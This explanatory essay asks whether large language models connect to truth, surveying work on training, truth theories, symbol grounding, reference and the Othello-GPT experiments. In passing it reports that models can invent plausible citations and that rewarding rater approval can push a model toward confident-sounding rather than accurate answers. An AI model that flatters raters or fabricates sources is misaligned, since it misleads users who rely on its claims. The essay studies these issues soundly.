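# Do Large Language Models Have a Connection to Truth? Grounding, Training Data and the Verification of Claims

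## What would it mean for a language model to be connected to truth?

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, answer questions on nearly every subject people write about, and many of their answers are right. But a model learns mostly from text. It has not visited the cities it describes or run the experiments it summarises. Philosophers, linguists and AI researchers disagree about whether such a system is connected to truth. Some conclude that it has no real connection, and that its correct answers are a by-product of imitating human writing. Others reply that the people who wrote the text often knew what they were talking about, which gives the model an indirect connection to truth.

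This question is hard to answer partly because people use "connected to truth" to mean several different things. Distinguishing them requires some background on how models learn and on what philosophers mean by truth and knowledge.

### How a language model learns

A language model is a neural network that has learned to predict the next token of a text. A token is a word or a piece of a word, and a neural network is a program whose behaviour depends on a very large set of adjustable numbers, its weights. Given the unfinished sentence "The capital of Venezuela is", the model computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary that this token comes next. It might assign 0.90 to "Caracas", 0.03 to "the" and 0.001 to "Maracaibo", another Venezuelan city. (These figures are illustrative and treat each name as a single token.) Millière and Buckner (2026), in *The Philosophy of Language Models*,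 write the quantity as P(tokenᵢ | token₁, token₂, …, tokenᵢ₋₁), the probability of a token given all the tokens before it. To produce a whole answer, the system picks a likely token, adds it to the sequence and repeats the process with the longer sequence.

The weights get most of their values in pretraining, the first and largest stage of training. Developers run the network over websites, books, articles and computer code, often trillions of words in total. At each position, the training program compares the model's prediction with the token that came next and computes a penalty, usually −log p, where p is the probability the model gave that token. If the text continues with "Caracas", the penalty is about 0.11 if the model gave that token a probability of 0.90, and about 2.3 if it gave 0.10. The program then adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the penalty.

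This penalty depends only on the text. If a document contains the sentence "The capital of Venezuela is Maracaibo", the penalty falls as the model gives more probability to "Maracaibo", even though the sentence is false. "Caracas" gets the highest probability overall because writers have put it there far more often than any other city, and they did so mostly because it is the capital.

A model that has only been pretrained continues text well but is poor at conversation. Given the question "What is the capital of Venezuela?", it may continue with a second quiz question. In post-training, developers teach it to answer by training it on example questions with good replies, then adjusting it towards the replies that human raters prefer. For some tasks they also reward answers that pass a software check, such as a program that passes its tests. Reynolds (2026) points out in *Grounding Without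 Corrective Control* that rewarding a rater's approval pushes the model towards approval, while a reward from a checker pushes it towards whatever standard the checker applies. A rater who sees "Caracas" may look it up, or may simply like the more confident reply. A checker that compares the answer with a stored key will reward a wrong answer if the person who wrote the key made a mistake.

Saying that a language model "just predicts the next word" does not settle whether it is connected to truth. Millière and Buckner call the attempt to settle it this way the redescription fallacy. That description leaves out post-training, and the objective that shaped a system does not fully describe what the system can do. Many systems in use also fetch documents before answering (retrieval), run code or take in images, so Reynolds treats the purely text-bound system as a limiting case.

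### Truth and knowledge

A language model outputs a string of tokens, which is neither true nor false by itself. *A Categorical Analysis of Large Language Models* (2025) illustrates this with the string "Paris is the capital of France". One has to identify the proposition this string expresses before asking whether that proposition is true.

On the correspondence theory, a belief or statement is true if it corresponds to the way things are. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Truth* (2006) uses the belief that the singer Samuel Ramey sings. It is true because the world contains a matching fact, with Ramey and the property of singing as its parts. Deflationists think that truth has no underlying nature of this sort for a theory to describe. For them, everything significant about truth is in the equivalence schema:

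The proposition that *p* is true if, and only if, *p*.

The proposition that Caracas is the capital of Venezuela is true if, and only if, Caracas is the capital of Venezuela. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Deflationism About Truth* (1997) pairs this example with "The earth revolves around the sun". Political history explains why Caracas is the capital, and physics explains why the earth moves as it does. Deflationists think there is nothing further that makes both claims true.

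Their opponents also accept the schema and deny only that it fully explains truth. The dispute about language models can therefore proceed without settling the nature of truth. On either view, the answer "Caracas" is true if and only if Caracas is the capital of Venezuela. One can then ask whether the facts about Venezuela influence the model's output and whether a mistake could be discovered. Reynolds takes this approach, comparing the ways facts can constrain an output (such as perception, records and measurement) while leaving open what truth consists in. The older coherence theory fits less easily, since it defines truth as a relation among beliefs rather than between beliefs and the world. But both arguments below assume that a text can be wrong about the world.

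Truth requires nothing of the person who states it. Somebody flips a coin and never looks: it may be true that the coin landed heads, although nobody can tell. Knowledge requires more. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Analysis of Knowledge* gives the traditional analysis, justified true belief, on which a person knows a proposition if, and only if, three conditions hold:

1. the proposition is true;
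2. the person believes it;
3. the belief is justified, which is to say that the person holds it for good reason.

The demand for justification rules out lucky guesses but not all luck, as Gettier (1963) showed in *Is Justified True Belief Knowledge?* A person can have good reasons for a false belief and then arrive by accident at a true one. *Knowledge*, part of an introductory OpenStax textbook, quotes a simple case that Bertrand Russell described in 1948. A man looks at a stopped clock, which he thinks is going, at the moment when its hands happen to show the right time. His belief that it is 4:30 is true, and he has good reason for it if the clock has a reputation for reliability, but he does not know the time. Had he looked an hour later, he would have formed the same belief and been wrong. Philosophers call such examples Gettier cases, and no revision of the definition of knowledge as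 justified true belief has won wide acceptance.

Whether a language model could know anything depends on how strictly one takes these conditions. Krzanowski and Lipińska (2026), in *The Epistemological AI Turn*, hold that models do not have knowledge in this sense because they lack belief, justification and any evaluation of truth. Other standards are easier to meet. A teacher who wonders how many students know that Vienna is the capital of Austria may count the ones who answer "Vienna", and some philosophers take this to be a genuine, weaker sense of "know". Colin Radford described a quiz contestant who believes he is guessing but gets most of the dates in English history right, and thought that the man knows the dates without believing them. Process reliabilists count a belief as justified if the process behind it tends to produce a high proportion of true beliefs. None of this shows that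 a model knows that Caracas is the capital, but the objections that models have no beliefs and cannot give their reasons are weaker on some theories of knowledge than on others.

### Five senses of "connected to truth"

When someone affirms or denies that a language model is connected to truth, the claim may concern any of the following:

- accuracy: the model's answers are often true;
- reference: its words pick out real things, so that "Caracas" in an answer is about the city;
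- knowledge: the system knows what it states, by the standard of justified true belief or by some weaker one;
- aim: truth governs what the system outputs, and not merely plausibility or the approval of a reader;
- correction: when an answer is wrong, evidence has some route by which it can expose and repair the mistake.

People easily confuse accuracy, knowledge and aim because a careful human expert usually has all three. Broersen (2025) separates them in *The Knowledge-Behaviour Disconnect in LLM-based Chatbots*. He accepts that frequent correct answers may be enough for us to attribute knowledge to a chatbot, but argues that the chatbot does not base its conversation on this knowledge, and that more data and training will not change this.

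A model's answer may depend on checks that people made before they wrote its training text, which gives the model an inherited connection to truth. A live check uses evidence available now to correct the answer. If Venezuela moved its capital tomorrow, a model with fixed weights and no access to new documents would keep producing "Caracas", however careful the earlier writers had been. A model that retrieved that week's news would have the new fact in its input, though it might still misread it.

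An invented citation shows that an answer can have some of the five without the others. A user asks a model without search for a source on lead in drinking water, and the model outputs two surnames, a title, a journal and a year in the proper format. Reynolds uses such a citation as a case of output shaped by genre, where nothing in the process checks whether the article exists. If the article happens to exist, the answer is true, although most of a hundred answers from the same process might be false. The word "lead" and the name of the journal may well refer to real things, but they would do so even if nobody had written the article. As with the stopped clock, the truth of the answer is no reason to call it knowledge. The process was not aiming at truth either, since it would have produced the same citation if the article had not existed, and nothing would have caught the error.

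If a system searches a library catalogue before it answers, its citation may be worded exactly as it was without the search, but it is better supported because a non-existent article would fail the search. Reynolds draws the same contrast with the sentence "The sample contains 3.2 mg of lead". It may come from a calibrated laboratory test with logs and reference standards, or from a text-only model that produces it because such numbers suit the genre. The same facts would make the sentence true in both cases. The system with the search may still give a false answer if a librarian mistyped the year in the catalogue, even though its words refer, its procedure aims at the truth and a second catalogue could correct the mistake.

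### The two central arguments

The sceptical argument runs from the lack of physical interaction to the lack of any link to truth:

1. A language model learns from text. It has not perceived, measured or acted on most of the things that the text describes.
2. Only perceiving things and acting on them can tie words to those things and reveal whether statements about them are true.
3. So a language model's words have no tie to the things they appear to describe, and the model has no means of finding out whether its statements are true.
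4. A system that lacks both has no substantive connection to truth.
5. Therefore a language model has no substantive connection to truth.

The second premise combines two ideas that different critics stress. One is grounding, the connection between words or internal states and the things they are about. Harnad (2025) argues in *Category Learning, Turing Testing, LLMs & Symbol Grounding* that grounding requires sensorimotor capacity, particularly the capacity to act as well as sense. Emily Bender and Alexander Koller make a similar case with a thought experiment about an octopus that learns to imitate messages on an undersea cable. The other idea is testing. The computer scientist Richard Sutton told the interviewer Dwarkesh Patel in 2025 that "there's no ground truth in large language models". He said that with a model of the world, one predicts what will happen and then sees what happens.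 In his view, language models make no such prediction about the response to what they say.

The opposing argument starts from the people who wrote the text:

1. Many of them had seen, measured or otherwise checked what they wrote about, or had learned it from others who had.
2. What they wrote therefore depends in part on the facts. Had the facts been different, they would have written something different.
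3. Training makes a model's answers depend on what they wrote.
4. If the answers depend on the text, and the text depends on the facts, then the answers depend on the facts.
5. Therefore a language model has an indirect connection to truth.

In the running example, if Venezuela's government had always sat in Maracaibo, atlases, newspapers and school quizzes would have named Maracaibo, and the model would now give that token a high probability. Millière and Buckner similarly say that people's dealings with the world shaped the training text, which in turn shaped the model. People also learn most of what they know from what others say or write, which philosophers call testimony, though whether a model can receive testimony as a person does is a further question.

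The two arguments rest on the same account of how models learn, but they differ on whether people who have had contact with the world can pass it on, through their writing, to a system that has not. Their conclusions also differ in strength. The sceptical conclusion, in its strongest form, denies all five kinds of connection. The conclusion that there is an indirect link is weaker, and could be correct even for a model that correctly names Caracas as Venezuela's capital but has no way of noticing if the capital moves.

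## Can a system trained only on text refer to the world?

A sentence has to be about something before it can be true or false. If, as sceptics assume, only perceiving things and acting on them can connect words to those things, then "Caracas" in a language model's answer does not refer to the city, and the answer makes no claim about Venezuela that could be true or false. A reader may still take the answer as a true statement, but only because the reader supplies the meaning.

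In *Do Language Models' Words Refer?*, Mandelkern and Linzen (2023) imagine ants at a picnic that happen to trace the words "Peano proved that arithmetic is incomplete" in the sand. A friend called Luke, who is taking a logic class, sends the same sentence in a text message. Luke is wrong, because Kurt Gödel proved this, not the mathematician Giuseppe Peano. But Luke has said something false about Peano, whereas the ants have not said anything. Mandelkern and Linzen ask whether a model that outputs the sentence is in Luke's position or the ants'. They ask only whether the model's words refer to Peano, and set aside whether the model itself refers to him as a speaker does.

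### Harnad's dictionary

The best-known argument that a system trained only on text cannot refer to the world is older than language models. In *The Symbol Grounding Problem* (1990), Harnad imagined someone trying to learn Chinese from a dictionary that explains Chinese words in Chinese. Every word the learner looks up leads only to more Chinese words. Harnad thought this would be difficult for someone learning Chinese as a second language. Cryptologists have managed something like it with ancient languages, but they could draw on a first language and experience of the world. Harnad thought it would be impossible for someone learning Chinese as a first language, who would go from one meaningless symbol to the next without ever finding out what any of them meant.

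Harnad was criticizing the AI of the time, which manipulated symbols by explicit rules that depended only on the symbols' shapes. People could interpret the symbols, just as they can interpret the print in a book, but nobody thinks the book understands its print. The symbol grounding problem is to explain how symbols could have a meaning that belongs to the system itself rather than coming from the people who interpret them.

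He proposed starting from the senses. A learner needs internal copies of the patterns that objects cast on the sense organs, which are enough to tell one horse from another. It also needs detectors for the features that separate horses from mules, donkeys and everything else. The word "horse" then names whatever these detectors pick out. Other words can be learned from definitions. Someone who can already recognise horses and stripes can learn "zebra" from the words "a horse with stripes".

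More recently, Harnad has stressed the role of action in grounding. A learner grounds a word directly by treating things as members of a category and learning from the consequences whether they are. Harnad's work on dictionaries suggests that about 1,000 words grounded this way are enough to define all the others. But a text-only model lacks even those, and Harnad calls its performance cheating because it exploits an enormous amount of text written by people who have them.

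Harnad argues in *Vector Grounding?* (2023) that grounding can be indirect for most words, but not for all of them. He is replying to the objection that a model could borrow other people's experience, as a blind person learns about colour from people who can see. Blind people can understand what others tell them, he says, because they have grounded enough words in their own non-visual experience.

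### The octopus on the cable

Emily Bender and Alexander Koller applied a similar argument to language models in *Climbing towards NLU* (2020). In their thought experiment, two English speakers are stranded on neighbouring islands and exchange telegraph messages through an undersea cable. A superintelligent octopus taps the cable. It knows no English and has never seen anything on land, but it is very good at finding statistical patterns, and in time it can predict how each castaway will reply to the other. Then it cuts the cable and answers the messages itself. When one castaway writes about coconuts, the octopus sends the kind of reply the other would have sent.

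Bender and Koller thought that the octopus would eventually fail, for example when a castaway asked how to build a coconut catapult. Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023), in *The Vector Grounding Problem*, leave this part out when they retell the story, since language models often give plausible answers to such questions. The story keeps its force without it. Even if the castaways never notice the change, many people feel that the octopus is not telling them anything about coconuts. The argument behind this reaction is roughly as follows:

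1. A text-only model receives only form, that is, strings of words and the patterns in which they occur.
2. Meaning relates form to something outside language. Bender and Koller take this to be communicative intent, or what a speaker is trying to get across.
3. Form alone does not settle what a string is related to.
4. So a system that learns from form alone cannot learn meaning.

Step 3 is hard to deny if it is about marks on paper, because the same marks could have belonged to another language in which "coconut" meant rain. Lyre (2024), in *Understanding AI*, objects that large bodies of text mirror the world to some extent, so a system that learns their statistics learns more than the sceptic allows. He also treats grounding as a matter of degree along three dimensions, and credits current models with decent functional, weak social and indirect causal grounding.

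Steven Piantadosi and Felix Hill reject step 2. In their view, a word's meaning consists in the relations between its concept and others, and a model can learn many of those relations from text. Coelho Mollo and Millière accept this for words like "and", whose meanings plausibly consist entirely of the inferences they allow. The view is less convincing for "coconut". Whether there are coconuts on the island depends on what is there, and relations among words do not by themselves connect "coconut" to the fruit.

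### Do words need a speaker's intentions?

In *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, Hattangadi and Schoubye (2025) reach the sceptical conclusion from two premises. They argue that words have a literal meaning on a given occasion only if whoever produces them has suitable intentions, and that language models do not have such intentions.

They support the first premise with ambiguous sentences. Suppose Sita says "A bat is stuck in the window". She may mean a flying mammal or a piece of sports equipment, and her intention seems to determine which. To test whether the situation determines this instead, they change the case. Sita believes the object is an animal, but everyone else can see it is a cricket bat and takes her to be talking about that. They think most people would still judge that Sita said something false. If so, her intention determined what she said, even though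 nobody present could reasonably have understood her that way.

Ambiguity of this kind is common. In "Sita saw Maya from a distance. She was wearing her red glasses", either woman may be wearing the glasses, and they may belong to either. In "There is something in the boot", "boot" means footwear in Canada but may mean the luggage compartment of a car in Britain. Hattangadi and Schoubye extend the argument to words that are not ambiguous in English. Any string of letters could have had another meaning under other conventions, so something has to determine which conventions apply each time it is used. They argue that this is again the speaker's intention.

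Hattangadi and Schoubye rely partly on Bender and Koller for the second premise. The argument is that a model trained on text has no information about the things that words refer to, and so cannot intend to refer to them. If so, a model that outputs "Caracas is the capital of Venezuela" has not stated anything, true or false. Hattangadi and Schoubye still accept that people can acquire true beliefs, and even knowledge, from such outputs.

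The bat example shows that a speaker's intention can override the context when the two conflict, but Hattangadi and Schoubye would also need to show that context would settle nothing if there were no intention. A language model also has something that could separate the two senses of "bat." Goldstein and Levinstein, in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2026), describe how a model repeatedly updates the list of numbers that represents each token, using information from the tokens before it. The numbers for "bat" can therefore be different after a sentence about caves at dusk than after one about cricket, and the difference can affect what the model outputs next. Hattangadi and Schoubye could fairly answer that a difference in numbers is not an intention, but the dispute would then be about what counts as an intention, and a lack of contact with bats would no longer settle it.

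### Reference through the history of a word

Mandelkern and Linzen argue that a model's input is more than form, because the strings it learns from have a history. People wrote "Peano" because others had used the name before them, and this chain of uses goes back to the man. Their community's use of the name therefore already connects it to Peano, so a later user may not have to establish the connection again.

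This applies externalism about reference, which Saul Kripke and Hilary Putnam developed in the 1970s. Externalists hold that what a word refers to depends on the word's history and the speaker's community, and not only on what the speaker believes or has experienced. To see why, suppose Luke had never heard of Peano until he read an article consisting of one false sentence, "In 1931, Peano proved that arithmetic is incomplete". His only substantial belief about Peano is true of Gödel but not of Peano. If his beliefs determined the reference, "Peano" in his message would refer to Gödel and the message would be true. But the message is false, so "Peano" must refer to Peano.

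Putnam argued that what an ordinary noun refers to depends on more than the speaker's beliefs. Many people cannot tell an elm from a beech. If one of them points at an elm and says "This is a beech", the statement is false, so "beech" must refer to beeches even when that person uses it. This is partly because they defer to experts who can tell the trees apart. Putnam also imagined a Twin Earth where the liquid in the rivers looks and behaves like water but has another chemical composition, XYZ. Before anyone on either planet knows any chemistry, the two populations have the same beliefs about what they call "water". Yet the word refers to H₂O here and to XYZ there, because those are the substances people on each planet have used it for.

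A model that trains on the article Luke read and then outputs the same false sentence has, like Luke, no experience of Peano. For Mandelkern and Linzen, whether the model refers to Peano then depends entirely on whether it belongs to a linguistic community whose use of "Peano" goes back to him. They do not claim to have shown that it does. The evidence in favour is that chatbots use language in fairly ordinary ways.

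A sceptic may say that a member of the community must intend to use its words as the community does. Mandelkern and Linzen distinguish two versions of this requirement. The stronger version would require Luke to intend "Peano" to refer to whoever fits his beliefs, and his own case shows that this is wrong. The weaker version requires only an implicit intention to follow the established use, which even a small child may have. They leave open whether a language model has such an intention, and warn only against holding models to a standard that children would fail.

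Luke learns one new name from the article, but he already speaks the language and has seen and handled many of the things it describes. Harnad can therefore accept everything externalists say about Luke. Luke grounds "Peano" indirectly, through hundreds of words that he grounded directly, whereas a model would have to borrow every word it has.

Mandelkern and Linzen's last thought experiment bears on this reply, although they do not present it as an answer to Harnad. A man called Izzy has lived in a sensory deprivation chamber since birth. His only contact with the outside is a screen that displays text and responds to his brainwaves. Somehow he learns to use it well, and he sends messages such as "Get me out of here!" and "Peano proved that arithmetic is incomplete". They expect most people would say that he had joined the linguistic community and was referring to Peano. If so, it is possible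 to borrow an entire language. The example's weakness is that Izzy is human, and readers may count his words as meaningful because they already assume that somebody in the chamber wants to get out.

In *Does Thought Require Sensory Grounding?* (2023), the philosopher David Chalmers argues that there could in principle be "pure thinkers", beings that think but have no senses at all. If he is right, a lack of senses is not enough to show that a language model cannot think. This challenges the assumption, shared by Harnad and the sceptical argument, that all meaning has to start from the senses. But a being without senses might be able to think about numbers, or about itself, and still be unable to think about coconuts. Showing that a model's word "coconut" refers to coconuts therefore also requires an account of how the word becomes connected to them. Causal history is one candidate.

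### Reference through selection

Coelho Mollo and Millière offer a different account, based on what training does inside a model. They first restate Harnad's problem for language models, which do not use the kind of symbols he had in mind. A model represents each token as a vector, a long list of numbers, and training tends to give similar vectors to words that occur in similar contexts. The vectors are therefore not arbitrary in the way that the shapes of letters are. But if they are related only to one another, they still seem to have no connection to the world. Coelho Mollo and Millière call this the vector grounding problem.

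Part of the difficulty, they argue, is that researchers use "grounding" for five different relations.

| Kind of grounding | What it connects | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Referential | a representation and the thing it is about | "dog" and dogs |
| Sensorimotor | a word and sensory or motor representations in the same system | "dog" and an inner image of a dog |
| Relational | a word and other words | "dog" and "pet" |
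| Communicative | the interpretations of two speakers | both take "dog" to mean the same animal |
| Epistemic | a word and stored information | "dog" and a database entry on dogs |

Only referential grounding connects words to the world. An inner image of a dog, like a database entry, is another representation, and connecting a word to it does not explain how that representation comes to be about dogs. Cojocariu (2026), in *How Do We Ground ‘Grounding’*, agrees that only referential grounding matters here but considers the problem unsolved. Harnad would say that the table misdescribes his view, because by direct grounding he means the capacity to recognise dogs and deal with them, which is a relation to dogs rather than to images of them.

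Coelho Mollo and Millière take two conditions for an internal state to have referential grounding from philosophical theories of representation. First, the state must carry information about the thing it refers to, as smoke carries information about fire because fire causes it. Second, the state must have the function of carrying that information. This condition is needed because a representation can be mistaken, and smoke carries information without being able to be mistaken. They explain functions by a history of selection. Hearts have the function of pumping blood because earlier hearts helped animals survive by pumping blood, which is why hearts still exist. Similarly, certain cells in the visual cortex have the function of detecting edges because evolution selected them for it. When an optical illusion makes these cells respond to an edge that isn't there, they misrepresent the scene.

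A language model can meet the first condition fairly easily. People who deal with the world wrote its training text, so its internal states can indirectly carry information about the world. Coelho Mollo and Millière compare this to the way most people can think about enriched uranium without ever having been near any. How much knowledge a model can inherit this way is a separate question.

The second condition is harder to meet, because pretraining selects for predicting tokens, and a prediction succeeds or fails by comparison with a text. They therefore turn to post-training. Developers might show raters pairs of answers and ask them to choose the one with fewer falsehoods. Training then makes the preferred answers more probable. It strengthens internal states that carry information about the facts because those states help produce such answers, and this gives them the function of tracking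 the facts. If the model later outputs a falsehood, the states have failed in their function, much as the edge-detecting cells do in an illusion.

Coelho Mollo and Millière are more tentative about pretraining. There are far more ways to describe a situation than there are situations, so a network that keeps track of the situation can often predict text more efficiently than one that memorises wordings. Their main example is *Othello-GPT*, a small model trained on lists of moves in the board game Othello without being given the rules or shown a board. Goldstein and Levinstein report that researchers trained simple classifiers to read the state of each square from the model's internal activity, with an error rate of only 1.7 per cent. In further experiments, researchers altered the activity so that it represented one of the opponent's discs as the player's, and the model's predicted moves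 changed to fit the altered board. But Othello has fixed rules and 64 squares, and Coelho Mollo and Millière expect pretraining to have this effect only in limited domains. *Beyond Hooking Onto the World* (2026) also attributes any reference that models may have to training on human language, because people's use of words has left traces in language that training turns into stable numerical relations.

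#### Images and bodies

If selection is what matters, images and robot bodies are neither necessary nor sufficient for reference. CLIP, a model trained to match pictures with their captions, connects words to images. But its training rewards only correct matches, so Coelho Mollo and Millière doubt that its states have the function of representing the things in the pictures. Similarly, in SayCan, a language model breaks an instruction down into steps and a robot carries them out, but the robot's successes and failures never change the model. A text-only model whose post-training rewards accuracy may therefore be better grounded than either.

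Sensors and a body can help a system refer to the world if they are part of its training. RT-2, a robot system, learned to turn camera images and instructions into movements, and this training favoured internal states that helped the robot succeed. Coelho Mollo and Millière, in a later blog post on their paper, say the same of newer systems such as Google's Gemini Robotics. Harnad thinks that a robot which could learn to recognise and handle things would have a chance of grounding its words, but he disagrees with them about whether a system that has never handled anything could ground its words. Experiments on how well models capture sensory and motor concepts can show what such a system misses, but they cannot settle which theory of reference is correct.

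#### Objections to the selection account

Jumbly Grindrod finds it odd that post-training, a relatively marginal procedure, should determine whether there is meaning, since models are already impressive before it. Coelho Mollo and Millière reply that a system's impressiveness has nothing to do with whether its states have meaning. Simple animals have meaningful internal states, and a complex machine might produce impressive text without having such states.

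A more damaging worry concerns what post-training selects for. The argument works if raters check facts. If they reward confidence instead, the states that post-training strengthens have the function of pleasing raters. Coelho Mollo and Millière limit their conclusion to subjects where post-training has emphasised accuracy. Reference would then vary by topic, and would be firmer where raters had checked carefully than where they had skimmed.

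Wojciech Kryszak, commenting on the blog post, pointed out that engineers also tune the controllers in ordinary machinery until their internal states guide the machine successfully. If tuning is enough for meaning, such a controller may have some too. This is not a serious problem for Coelho Mollo and Millière, but it shows how modest their claim about language models is. They do not claim that a system with meaningful states understands anything, and the edge-detecting cells in the cortex, for example, do not understand edges.

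### Libraries and new names

On another view, a model's words can refer to the world even if the model has no intentions or meaningful internal states. The psychologist Alison Gopnik describes language models as a cultural technology that passes on what people have written, like the printing press or the library. Lederman and Mahowald (2024), in *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?*, call this view bibliotechnism and work out what it implies about meaning.

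When a biographer writes "Shakespeare was born in 1564", the name refers to the poet because the biographer uses it to refer to him. The name also refers to him in every printed copy of the book and in a photocopy of the page, even if a faulty photocopier made that copy by accident. Lederman and Mahowald say that the biographer's words have basic meaning and the copies have derivative meaning. Bibliotechnists accept that a language model has no intentions, but they argue that its words can refer without them because the writers of the training text had intentions. On their view, the ants' pattern in the sand is different because nobody's writing caused it.

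But language models mostly produce sentences that nobody has written before. To see how a new sentence could have derivative meaning, Lederman and Mahowald consider two simple programs. The first copies out single words picked at random from human writing. Each "Shakespeare" it prints refers to the poet because it is a copy, but the strings have no meaning as sentences. Even "Shakespeare was born in 1564" would have none, because the words would have come together by chance.

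The second program takes a human sentence and replaces each name with another name from its data. Given the sentence about Shakespeare, it might print "Barack Obama was born in 1564". This sentence is new and false, but it is meaningful because the name has its own causal history and the structure comes from the original. Lederman and Mahowald offer a rough test for this second kind of inheritance: whether the output would reliably have a certain feature if the data had it, and reliably lack it if the data did not. A modern language model is far more complicated, but they argue that much of its new text inherits meaning in a similar way. Mandelkern and Linzen describe Lederman and Mahowald's position as the view that the model's words refer because the model is causally sensitive to whether its data are intelligible, and that it does not have to belong to a linguistic community.

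Hattangadi and Schoubye could press the point about ambiguity. A photocopy of "A bat is stuck in the window" keeps the sense its author intended, but a new sentence from a model has no single author, and the training text uses "bat" for both the animal and the piece of sports equipment. The bibliotechnist has to say that the surrounding words, which also have histories, make the new "bat" a continuation of one use rather than the other. In many sentences they do, but when a sentence fits both uses equally well, there may be no fact about which is meant.

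Lederman and Mahowald think that bibliotechnism has a harder problem with new names. Suppose that a user asks a model to compose a short tune in letter notation and give it a name. The model writes out a tune, calls it "Varnel's Reel", and a few lines later suggests a change to the third bar of Varnel's Reel. The name seems to refer to the new tune. But nobody in the training text used it for that tune, which did not exist, so the reference cannot be a copy of an earlier one. (The example is invented, but it has the structure that they describe.)

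If a human composer did this, we could easily explain it by saying that the composer intended the name for the tune. Lederman and Mahowald suggest that the same explanation may apply to the model. According to interpretationism, a theory of mind, to have beliefs, desires and intentions is just to behave in ways that others can explain well by treating you as a rational being with such states. Anyone who gives this theory some credence should therefore count a model's use of new names as some evidence that it has such states. That would undermine both Hattangadi and Schoubye's second premise and the comparison with libraries.

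The sceptic can reject interpretationism, and many philosophers think that having a belief takes more than behaving as if one had it. Or the sceptic can say that the user does the naming, by asking for a name and taking "Varnel's Reel" to stand for the tune. The user and the program then share a small convention in which only the user needs intentions. Lederman and Mahowald think that attempts to save bibliotechnism make it so complicated that it loses much of its appeal. The second reply also becomes awkward if one program names something and another uses the name before any person has read it.

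### What reference would establish

If the sceptic is wrong and "Caracas" in a model's answer does refer to the city, then facts about Venezuela make the answer true or false, but this doesn't mean the answer is likely to be true. "The capital of Venezuela is Maracaibo" refers to a real country and a real city, and it is false because that city is not the country's capital. Luke's message and the sentence about Obama's birth refer just as well. Coelho Mollo and Millière say that a model prone to hallucination can have internal states that are about the world, since a state has to represent something before it can misrepresent it.

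We would learn equally little about a model's accuracy from finding that it fails to refer. Coelho Mollo and Millière imagine an untrained model whose random starting weights happen to be identical to those of a fully trained one. On their theory, the untrained model's states represent nothing, because no process of selection produced them. Yet both models would give the same answers, and a reader who believed those answers would gain the same true and false beliefs from either. Harnad also allows that a person who has already grounded enough words can learn the meanings of new ones from an ungrounded source, such as a dictionary or a chatbot. What the person learns about Venezuela in this way will be true only if the text is accurate.

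## What does a model miss without physical interaction?

People can refer to coconuts without knowing how to open one. So even if the words of a language model trained only on text refer to real things, the model may lack much of what people learn by handling those things. How much it lacks is mostly a question for experiments.

Physical interaction supplies three things that usually come together: sensory input, the ability to intervene, and consequences for mistakes. Someone learning to fry an egg smells the hot butter, can turn up the gas and see what happens to the egg, and goes without breakfast if it burns. A system can have some of these without the others. A fixed security camera receives sensory input but cannot change anything in front of it, and a program that controls a simulated stove can intervene but suffers no consequences if it burns the egg.

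Reynolds treats perception, intervention and practical failure as separate ways of correcting an output against the facts. People have suffered from mistakes in everyday judgement for longer than from any other kind, and in everyday judgement these three ways have repeatedly corrected one another. In frontier science or remote history, the harm from a mistake may come late or be too diffuse to notice. Pretraining also penalises mistakes, but only mistakes in predicting what comes next in a text.

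### Watching and intervening

Intervening can reveal more than watching, as an invented example shows. A town has 100 homes, half with old pipes that shed lead into the water and half with new pipes. Some households have bought water filters. The table gives the number of homes of each kind and the lead in their tap water, in micrograms per litre.

| | With a filter | Without a filter |
|---|---|---|
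| Old pipes | 40 homes, 6 µg | 10 homes, 12 µg |
| New pipes | 10 homes, 1 µg | 40 homes, 2 µg |

A filter halves the lead in every home, but someone who only compares homes with and without filters will find more lead in the homes that have them, an average of 5 micrograms against 4. The comparison is misleading because households with old pipes bought most of the filters. If an engineer fitted filters in all 100 homes, the average would be 3.5 micrograms, and removing them all would raise it to 7.

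The computer scientist Judea Pearl introduced a notation for this difference. The average lead given that a home has a filter, E(lead | filter), is 5. The average lead if someone fits filters in every home, E(lead | do(filter)), is 3.5. An observer who had also recorded the age of the pipes could work out the second figure without fitting any filters, but would first have to realise that the pipes matter.

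*Will multimodal large language models ever achieve deep understanding of the world?* (2025) draws on Pearl to argue that models trained passively on text or images learn correlations but struggle to tell causes from coincidences. It claims that causal reasoning requires interventions and thinking about what would have happened otherwise, and that current models lack both because they have no body and no experience of acting.

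This argument is incomplete because people write down the results of their interventions. If the water company fits filters in a random half of the homes and publishes the lead levels, a model can learn the result from the report without performing the experiment. Most people who know that a filter reduces lead learned it this way too. Medical journals, repair manuals and cookery books contain many other results of interventions.

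A model that only reads cannot choose the next experiment. It also misses the results of things people try but don't write up, such as moving a particular mug two centimetres closer to the edge of a table.

### What a model can recover from text

Othello-GPT, a small model that learned to continue lists of Othello moves, shows how much a model can learn from a sequence of tokens about something it has never seen. Each token names the square where a player placed a disc. A move is legal only if it traps a line of the opponent's discs between the new disc and another of the player's own, and the trapped discs then change colour. Whether a move is legal therefore depends on the colours of the discs on the board, which the list never mentions.

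Classifiers can read the board from the model's internal activity, which shows that the information is there but not that the model uses it. Truth probes have the same limitation. To test whether Othello-GPT uses the information, Kenneth Li and colleagues, who built the model, altered its internal activity to change the colour of a disc. The model's predictions shifted to fit the altered board, even when no legal game could have produced it. The list of moves had stayed the same, so a model that relied on the list alone should have made the same predictions as before.

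Othello is a favourable case because the rules never change, and anyone who knows them can reconstruct the whole board from the list of moves. Some writing about Caracas is wrong, and most of what readers can be expected to know already is left out.

Even in this favourable case, the model may track only part of the board. Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, trained several networks on 20 million Othello games. One was a transformer, the type of network behind most language models, and its top prediction was a legal move 99.9 per cent of the time. The researchers then gave every board a random label, 0 or 1, trained the network a little further on 100 labelled examples and checked how it labelled other games. A network that relies on the board should give two games the same label if they have reached the same board, and tend to give them different labels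 if they have not.

The transformer scored 0.70 for treating identical boards alike and 0.62 for telling different boards apart, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is uninformative. The same network without any training on Othello moves scored 0.71 and 0.84. The trained transformer was especially likely to treat two different boards as the same if they allowed the same next moves. When Vafa and colleagues trained another network to reconstruct the board, it often produced a wrong board with exactly the same legal moves as the true one. They suggest that such networks recover just enough of the board to work out which moves are legal, which is all that the training rewarded.

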